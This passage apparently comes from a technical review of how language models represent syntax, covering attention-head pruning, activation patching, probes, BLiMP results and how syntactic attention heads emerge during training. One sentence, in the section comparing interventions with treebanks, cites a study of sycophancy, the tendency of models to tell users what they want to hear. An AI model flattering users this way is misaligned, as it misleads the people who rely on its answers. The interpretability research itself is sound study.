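The pruning result is better evidence of reliance than relation accuracy alone, because the procedure used no information about grammar and still kept attention heads that follow syntactic relations. But the encoder's other weights continued to change while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over functions from the ones being removed. Voita and colleagues saw this happen as pruning went on, when some positional heads also began to follow syntactic relations. A syntactic head in the pruned model may therefore have acquired its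 function during pruning.

BLEU is also a coarse measure of grammar. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) point out that general scores like BLEU are insensitive to mistakes in the few words, such as pronouns, that depend on context. A pruned model could get more verb endings wrong with very little drop in its BLEU score.

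When Voita and colleagues used gates to prune attention heads throughout the translation model, the encoder's heads were removed first. The heads that connect the translation to the source sentence remained longest. Models trained from scratch with the same arrangement of heads as the pruned models did worse, by about half a BLEU point at the highest levels of pruning on WMT. A model may thus benefit during training from attention heads that it can later do without.

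### Removing attention heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one attention head at a time to zero without retraining the rest of the model. They tested an English-to-French translation model and a BERT-base model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

Removing an attention head usually made little difference. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points from a score of 36.05. The researchers also reduced whole layers, one at a time, to their single best head. In BERT, this never changed accuracy significantly. In the translation model, doing this to one layer that connects the translation to the source lowered the score by 13.56 points.

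They then removed attention heads from all layers together, starting with those whose removal a gradient-based estimate predicted would matter least. The results can be set beside those from the gates:

| Study and model | Attention heads removed | Loss | Did other weights adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues, encoder | 79% | 0.15 BLEU | yes |
| Voita and colleagues, whole translation model | 60% | 0.24 BLEU | yes |
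| Michel and colleagues, whole translation model | 20% | none noticeable | no |
| Michel and colleagues, BERT | 40% | none noticeable | no |

Performance fell sharply beyond 20% and 40%. The two translation models differ in size and language, but the chance to adapt probably explains much of the gap between 60% and 20%. A trained model therefore uses many more attention heads than it would need if it could adapt.

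Michel and colleagues did not examine what the removed attention heads attend to, so their experiments can't show whether syntactic heads matter more. Judging whether one sentence follows from another may also require little grammar. Kovaleva and colleagues had likewise found that disabling single attention heads in BERT often did no harm, including two that linked verbs to their semantic roles.

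### Redundancy and backup attention heads

If removing one attention head barely hurts a model's performance, the model may not use that head, or something else may do the same job. When two attention heads supply the same information, disabling either one alone may change nothing, so each would seem unnecessary even though disabling both ruins the prediction. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2's circuit for repeated names, where some attention heads contribute little until the name movers are disabled, and then take over from them.

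In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) indicate how common such redundancy is. They fitted gates to the attention heads of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They left all the other weights unchanged, so the heads' functions could not drift as they had in the translation encoder. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. An attention head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. If the gate opens or closes according to the pressure, the attention head is irrelevant to the task.

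On a set of syntax tasks, 63% of attention heads were irrelevant and about 26% helped, but which heads helped depended on the random starting point of the fitting procedure. Across ten runs, only 0.7% to 1.5% of a model's heads helped every time, while 68% to 73% helped at least once. On mathematics tasks, 18% to 38% helped every time.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several small sets of attention heads, each sufficient for the task. So the attention heads left after one pruning run are enough for the task, but another run might have kept a different set. However, the tasks in this experiment are broader than following a subject or an object, so a particular relation could still depend on fewer attention heads.

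Disabling a component can also exaggerate its importance. Setting its output to zero removes whatever it contributes to every sentence, and later layers may work badly with an input unlike any they received in training. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing the output with one the model produced for a closely matched sentence.

### Questions with a missing object, and words like "any"

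*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses activation patching to study filler-gap dependencies. In "What did she buy?", "what" is the object of "buy", but the place after the verb, where an object usually goes, is empty. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap.

Their test compares the beginnings of two sentences:

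- The man knows who the teacher liked
- The man knows that the teacher liked

The first can end here, so a period is a good continuation. The second still needs an object, such as "her". The researchers ran the model on the first sentence, replaced the activity of one component with its activity from the second, and measured how far the prediction moved from the period towards "her":

$$\text{score} = \log\left(\frac{p(\text{period})}{p(\text{her})} \cdot \frac{p'(\text{her})}{p'(\text{period})}\right)$$

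Here *p* is a probability before patching and *p′* is the probability after it. For example, if the period were 40 times as likely as "her" before patching and twice as likely afterwards, the score would be log(40/2), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If patching a component doesn't change this ratio, the component scores 0. The researchers averaged the scores over many pairs, patching in both directions.

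The seven constructions included questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". In Pythia 1B, which has 128 attention heads, the same three stood out across the constructions: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer and number, counting from 0). The scores suggest that feed-forward networks in the early layers process the filler, these attention heads carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward networks turn it into a prediction. Sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern, even though the two linked words were a similar distance apart, so these heads don't simply carry any information over that distance. The same heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences from a treebank. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also have a mechanism shared across constructions, in relatively earlier layers.

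"Any" and "ever" gave a different result. These words need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or a condition. "If the guest eats any" is fine, but "while the guest eats any" is odd. The important components varied across eight such contexts. Some of the attention that mattered was in earlier layers with "no" than with "if". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as structure, in ways that differ between contexts. Linguists also disagree about these words. An early theory gave a single condition for all the contexts, and later ones distinguish several kinds, so the lack of a shared mechanism in the model doesn't clearly conflict with linguistics.

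To test the three attention heads on other material, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied their output by up to 2 and ran the BLiMP grammar tests. Scores on filler-gap sentences rose, or stayed the same where they were already nearly perfect. Scores also rose on reflexive pronouns, on "any" and "ever", and on subject-verb agreement with another noun between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka infer that these attention heads may help with hierarchical structure in general, which would make "filler-gap attention heads" too narrow a name. Amplifying three other attention heads from the same layers would show how specific the benefit is to these three.

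They also tried a trained method that searches for a single direction in the model's activations that carries the filler-gap information. It gave good results on sentences built from its training vocabulary but failed to generalise to new words and templates. Patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on both kinds of sentence.

### Agreement and feed-forward networks

Attention heads are only part of the network, and some grammar may depend more on the rest. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* covers all 67 BLiMP phenomena in seven decoder-only models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the researchers selected the 1% of units (single numbers in the model's vectors) whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on new sentence pairs.

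When the researchers set the selected 1% of units to zero, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The selected units matter more than random ones, but how much more is uncertain, since the gap also depends on the method. When the researchers set the units to an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. When they set 5% of the units to zero, it fell by 15.2 and 12.7 points, respectively.

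Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category within the models, but their control experiment makes this less certain. They selected units that respond when a noun or verb is swapped for another and the sentence stays grammatical. The agreement units shared 13% with these, which is close to the overlap between kinds of agreement and higher than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to changes of individual words.

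The overlap extends across languages. In Gemma, agreement phenomena in English and Russian shared 10% of their units on average, and those in English and Chinese shared 2%. Among 57 languages, pairs with similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement.

The paper reports that agreement mostly involves feed-forward networks and that filler-gap dependencies mostly involve attention, based on a separate search within each layer. Words like "any" and binding (the rules for which antecedents a pronoun such as "herself" can have) also involved attention more. The evidence for this division is differences in activity. The main experiment, which disabled units, can't separate the two because it acted on the vectors between layers, where the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks are already added together. The search also doesn't identify individual attention heads,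 because each head can affect every unit in the layer's output.

The result for filler-gap dependencies still agrees well with Kumon and Yanaka's, which came from a different method. The result for agreement suggests a limit on what any search of attention heads can find. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) provides more evidence for such a limit. When components were removed one at a time from a model that performs syntactic transformations, feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. Attention may still be necessary in such cases, because a feed-forward network can match a verb to its subject only if attention has brought information about the subject to the verb's position.

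### Attention heads that switch word order

Translation can require a different word order as well as different words. French puts most adjectives after the noun, as in *la voiture verte* ("the green car"), while Dutch puts them before it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses this difference to test whether models determine word order separately from the language.

In one example, the model is translating "I saw the green car" into French and has reached *J'ai vu la*, so the next word should be *voiture*. The researchers replaced the activity of one layer with activity from a different task, translating "I saw the red chair" into Dutch. What happened in Llama 3 8B depended on the layer:

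| Layer from which the change takes effect | Predicted word | What has switched |
|---|---|---|
| before 14 | *voiture* (French, "car") | nothing |
| 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | word order |
| 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | word order, language and content |

At layer 14 the model still predicts a French word about the green car, but it now puts the adjective first. In eight of nine combinations of model and construction, word order switched first, then language, then content. The constructions also included the order of verbs and objects and the position of verbs such as "must".

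The researchers then patched single attention heads in the layer where the order switches. Head 25 in layer 14 stood out in Llama 3, as did head 0 in layer 15 in Aya Expanse 8B. Patching either one made words that fit the other order up to three to five times as likely as patching an average head in the same layer did. In mGPT, a smaller multilingual model, the effect was spread over several heads, and the strongest of these also affected the choice of language.

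Such ratios can make a small effect look large. Even patching a whole layer in Llama 3 raised the probability of words like *verte* by at most 9 percentage points on average. The researchers also replaced the attention head's output with its average output for a different target language. Predictions changed more if that language had the other word order than if it had the same one, but the changes were small. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, they did not appear when the original target language was German.

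The attention head may also do something simpler than select a word order. After *la*, putting the noun first is the same as predicting a noun as the next word, so the head could pass on the class of the next word without representing the order of the whole phrase.

### Can the grammar in a model's activations predict its performance?

If models rely on the syntactic structure that researchers can read from their activations, we might expect models with more readable structure to do better on grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. They trained three kinds of probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, to recover dependency links from each model's vectors. They then checked whether the probes' scores on BLiMP sentences predicted the models' accuracy on BLiMP.

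The probes' scores hardly predicted the models' accuracy on BLiMP. The structural probe's scores explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant, and those of a probe trained to find each word's governor explained none. Only one of BLiMP's 13 broader categories, agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent, showed a significant relationship with any of the syntactic probes. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe with no information about grammar, trained only to recover how similar words are in an older set of word vectors, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

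Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single sentences from four of BLiMP's harder tests and identified the link that seemed most relevant in each, such as the one between a verb and its subject. They then compared whether a model found this link with whether it chose the grammatical sentence. In three of the four tests, most models did both or neither in only 40% to 60% of cases, about what we would expect if the two were unrelated and each succeeded half the time.

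Comparing models in this way can miss a real connection. If all the models encode enough structure for the task, small differences in probe scores may not affect their accuracy. The researchers also made no interventions, so the result does not show that the models ignore the structure, only that a good probe score can't replace a grammar test.

### Does intervention find the same attention heads as a treebank?

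Voita and colleagues found that the attention heads that matched dependency relations were among the last to be pruned, which is the strongest evidence that the two methods agree. In decoder-only models, Sashida and colleagues used a treebank to select attention heads and found that flattening them usually did more damage than flattening random ones. However, they did not match the random heads to the selected ones by how much flattening changed them.

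Maka and colleagues found much less agreement. They studied how language models choose words that depend on earlier sentences, such as the German pronoun for "it". They distinguished three senses of an attention head's function: the head attends to the relevant word, the model relies on it doing so, or the model would perform better if the head attended to that word more. To test these separately, they set the attention weight on the relevant word to a chosen value and scaled the other weights to keep the total the same.

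In EuroLLM 1.7B, attention head 14-9 attends strongly from the position where the model is about to write the pronoun to the corresponding position in the English sentence. Yet setting that attention weight anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99 did not significantly change how often the model preferred the right pronoun. Maka and colleagues suspect that the model can do without this head because other heads follow the same link. Forcing attention head 21-15 to attend to the English pronoun raised accuracy from 83.1% by 3.6 points, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on that head.

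Interventions can also find attention heads that a treebank search would miss. The head that switches word order in Llama 3 affects a phrase the model hasn't written yet, so there may be no pair of words to look up in a treebank. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), describes a head that did not stand out on any of six measures of its attention and output, even though disabling it made a difference.

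The same three attention heads handle filler-gap dependencies that Universal Dependencies (UD) labels as different relations. UD labels "who" as the object of the verb in "who the teacher liked", but as an oblique modifier in "who the dancer is listening to". The attention heads therefore follow a category that linguists recognise but that has no label of its own in UD.

Researchers could also use these sentences to compare the two methods directly. They could rank Pythia's 128 attention heads by how often "liked" attends most to "who", and again by how much patching each head changes the prediction. If heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 came first in both rankings, the treebank test would have found the heads that the model uses. If those three heads attended mostly to other words, they might be collecting information about "who" that earlier layers had already copied to those words' positions, and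 a search based on attention weights would overlook them.

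## When in training do such attention heads appear, and does learning grammar depend on them?

To test whether a model needs an attention head to learn grammar, researchers have to follow the model through training and restrict what it can learn. Disabling the head in a finished model only shows whether the model can do without it now, and the head may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be a side effect of learning something else. Few researchers have run such tests during training. Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of studies intervene on a model, and most work on models' internals examines them after training has ended.

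### A sudden rise in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from scratch three times. At each saved checkpoint, they compared its attention weights with annotated Wall Street Journal sentences, found the best attention head for each dependency relation, and pooled the results. They call the pooled score UAS (unlabeled attachment score), but it is more lenient than a parser's UAS because they use the treebank's label to choose which attention head makes the prediction for each word.

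To date the rise in this score, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in its curve, the step *t* that maximises

$$\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Here *f* is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If the score went from 10 to 12 and then to 30 (invented numbers), the bend at the middle point would be 18 − 2 = 16.

In all three runs, the score rose sharply at about the same time and then levelled off. The rise came at the start of a steep drop in BERT's prediction error, between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests began to rise shortly afterwards, while the error was still falling. On a few of these tests, accuracy dipped before it rose.

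The percentage of correct guesses can jump even when attention weights change smoothly, because a guess counts as correct only when the word's grammatical partner gets more attention than any other word. Chen and colleagues therefore also tracked the average attention weight on that partner, which rose just as abruptly.

They did not compare the score with a positional baseline, though, so some of the sudden rise may come from attention to neighbouring words.

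### How much training does it take?

Aoyama and Wilcox found a similar rise in small GPT-2 models and in Pythia, which they dated to the first checkpoint where the score passed a set threshold. The table compares the timing. Some of its figures are derived from batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update.

| Model | Text seen (tokens) | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.6 to 3.9 billion | 20,000 to 30,000 |
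| GPT-2 with two layers | 16 to 64 million | roughly 4,000 to 16,000 |
| Pythia | about 500 million | roughly 250 |

The amount of text and the number of updates before these heads appear vary across models. Aoyama and Wilcox found that both affect the timing, since changing the batch size of the same GPT-2 model changed when the heads appeared.

In ordinary training, more updates also mean more new text. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) separated the two by training a four-layer BERT for the same number of updates on fixed collections of 1,000 to 60,000 short texts. The best attention head's match with the treebank rose sharply once the collection was large enough. With too few texts, the model began to memorise them and this rise did not occur, so repeating the same sentences can't replace seeing new ones.

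They also offer a mathematical reason for the suddenness, using a much simpler attention model that has to find one informative token among random ones. Let *m* be the overlap between an attention head and a useful pattern in the data. It starts close to zero and at first grows exponentially:

$$m(t) = m(0)\,e^{Ct}$$

The overlap takes as long to grow from 0.001 to 0.01 as from 0.01 to 0.1, so it stays too small to notice for a long time. The constant *C* is larger for patterns that reduce the prediction error more. Under simplifying assumptions, the time and the amount of data needed are both proportional to 1/*C*.

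If dependency relations behaved like these patterns, the more useful ones should appear first. But in the small BERT, the four most frequent relations (case markers, noun compounds, determiners and subjects) all emerged at about the same collection size. BERT may learn them together, or they may all benefit from a shared ability, such as attending to neighbouring words.

Research on other patterns doesn't give a clear order either. *Start Making Sense(s)* finds that in Pythia's smallest model, attention from an ambiguous noun to a clarifying word before it, as in "marinated lamb", rises around steps 1,000 to 2,000. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that attention to the previous word also emerges at about step 1,000. The diagonal that Zhao and Du saw in identity chains was also there by then. The first two patterns partly overlap,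 since "marinated" is also the word just before "lamb".

### Training BERT with a penalty

BLiMP accuracy rises just after the attention heads specialise, which suggests a connection, but many things change in a network at that stage. Comparing finished models doesn't help settle this. Chen and colleagues compared 25 publicly released BERT-base models that differ only in their random starting point and order of training data, and found no correlation between how closely attention matches the treebank and accuracy on BLiMP.

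They therefore changed the training itself. An automatic parser marked the grammatical links in the training text, and the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs } i,j} \Big( \max_{h}\, \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h}\, \alpha^{h}_{ji} \Big)$$

For each pair of linked words, the term takes the largest attention weight that any attention head *h* gives in each direction. A positive λ penalizes these weights and a negative λ rewards them. Suppose the largest weight is 0.9 from "dog" to "chased" and 0.3 in the other direction. With λ at 0.001, the value used for suppression, the pair adds 0.0012. In a long text, 500 such links would add 0.6, about a third of the prediction error that ordinary BERT reaches after 100,000 steps.

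The table gives the averages of three runs for each kind of training:

| Attention to grammatical partners | Error, 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%) | Error, 300,000 steps | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

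Suppression throughout training prevented the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy. Poorer word prediction alone can't explain this, because the model with promoted attention had the largest word-prediction error but did as well on BLiMP as ordinary BERT. The size of the 13-point gap between the ordinary and suppressed models at 300,000 steps is uncertain, because each has a standard error of 5 points.

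Promoting the pattern improved grammatical ability little, if at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that the match with the treebank only has to reach a certain level for grammatical ability to develop. This would also explain why the two were not correlated across the 25 finished models, if all of them had passed that level.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a match between a finished model and a treebank, because an attention head can match a relation without contributing anything. It is also more informative than disabling parts of a finished model, where later layers may work badly simply because they no longer receive the kind of input they were trained on. A model trained under a penalty avoids this problem because it has hundreds of thousands of steps to learn another solution.

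### What else might the penalty remove?

The penalty on attention between grammatically linked words may also suppress attention to neighbouring words in general, because many linked words are neighbours. In the suppressed BERT, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, and this change alone could lower BLiMP scores.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect something closely associated with the pattern they measured. They respond that when they lifted the penalty at different times, BLiMP accuracy still rose after the match with the treebank did. But attention to neighbouring words would probably have recovered at the same moment. A better control would penalise attention between words that are equally far apart but not grammatically linked. Neither their study nor the later one on GPT-2 reports such a control.

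The suppressed models still learned some grammar, scoring 62% to 67% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. The penalty applies only to attention between directly linked words, so information can still pass between them through a third word. In "the dog chased the cat", the second "the" could attend to "dog", and "chased" could then attend to that "the" in a later layer. Neither pair is linked in the tree, so neither is penalized. Nobody has checked whether the models do this. Chen and colleagues write that BERT eventually develops other ways to represent some of the abilities it would otherwise build on these attention heads.

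The prediction error of the suppressed models drops suddenly at about step 6,000, well before the sudden drop in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this early drop to an alternative strategy. To identify the strategy, they hid one word in extracts of various lengths. The suppressed models improved on long extracts before short ones, which suggests that they started by using the general topic of a passage rather than the words next to the gap.

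### Brief suppression

If the two strategies compete, holding back the grammatical one for a while might let BERT benefit from both. Chen and colleagues tried lifting the penalty after different numbers of steps and chose 3,000 because it gave the lowest prediction error at 100,000 steps. Grammatical attention then rose sooner and by more than in ordinary training, and the error at 100,000 steps was 1.75, compared with 1.77. Choosing the best-performing setting may account for part of this small gain, which had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

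The timing mattered more when suppression lasted longer. Lifting the penalty at around step 6,000, in the middle of the early drop in error, produced the worst models on every measure. With even longer suppression, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred, and predictions remained worse than in ordinary training. BERT seems able to learn the grammatical pattern late, but not after it has come to rely on another way of predicting words.

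### Suppression and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox used the same kind of penalty to study whether language models process sentences as people do. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict. To measure how well a model captures this, the researchers predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then added the model's surprisal and calculated how much the prediction improved.

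The improvement in predicting reading times grows early in training, peaks, and then often shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier work placed the peak at around two billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the peak came far sooner in their small GPT-2 models, close to the point where specialised attention heads appeared. This held for three of four collections of reading times, the exception being MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors in its data.

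They also tracked induction attention heads, which appear at a similar stage. A single-layer GPT-2 can't form these heads, but its fit to reading times also declined after a peak, so induction can't be the only cause of the decline. A model with no attention layers showed no decline.

Disabling attention heads one at a time in models from around this stage gave inconclusive results. Disabling heads that matched the treebank tended to improve the fit in GPT-2 but worsen it in Pythia, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

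Suppression during training had a clearer effect. In two-layer GPT-2 models, the stronger of two penalties on grammatical attention kept the match with the treebank close to zero for almost all of training. Both penalties lowered BLiMP scores, the stronger one by more, which agrees with the result for BERT. But the fit to human reading times mostly improved. On Natural Stories, a collection of stories that people read one word at a time, the ordinary model's fit declined after the peak, while the strongly penalised model's kept improving. Suppressing induction gave mixed results.

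The penalised models have less grammar but predict human reading better, even though people use grammar when they read. Aoyama and Wilcox suspect that the penalties limit what happens later in training, when models memorise rare words and names that readers find hard to predict. If so, any handicap might improve the fit, even one unrelated to grammar. Comparing the penalised models with others that predict text equally badly for a different reason would test this.

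### Different runs, different attention heads

Retraining a model from a different random start tends to produce the same kinds of attention heads at the same time in training, but in different layers. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* reports this for attention to the previous word in Pythia, where the timing was very regular. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares repeated runs of models similar to GPT and finds that attention heads in the middle layers vary most, especially in deeper models. Training with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, makes attention heads more alike across runs. The vectors that the layers pass on are much more stable than the attention heads.

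*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks the attention from a critical word to the earlier word that determines its form. This attention increases in a few attention heads at about the time a model starts applying a grammatical rule correctly to new sentences. The strongest heads are different for each grammatical phenomenon in the BLiMP benchmark.

Even within one training run, the attention heads a model depends on can change after it has learned a rule. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M, using openings such as "The guard near the doctors", which should continue with "is", not "are". The openings came in singular and plural pairs, and a model had to get both versions right. At step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of the pairs right, because they always preferred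 the singular verb. The median accuracy of the ten smaller models reached 96.9% by step 2,000, then fell to 91.7% by the end of training at step 143,000.

The researchers replaced the output of single attention heads to find which ones carried the subject's number to the position before the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of this information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. In all eleven models, the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training. The feed-forward neurons that process the subject's number changed less. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 most important neurons at step 18,000 were still among the most important at the end, but by then most of them sent their information through the layer 13 head. Studying only the finished model would therefore identify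 that head as the most important, although the model learned agreement using others.
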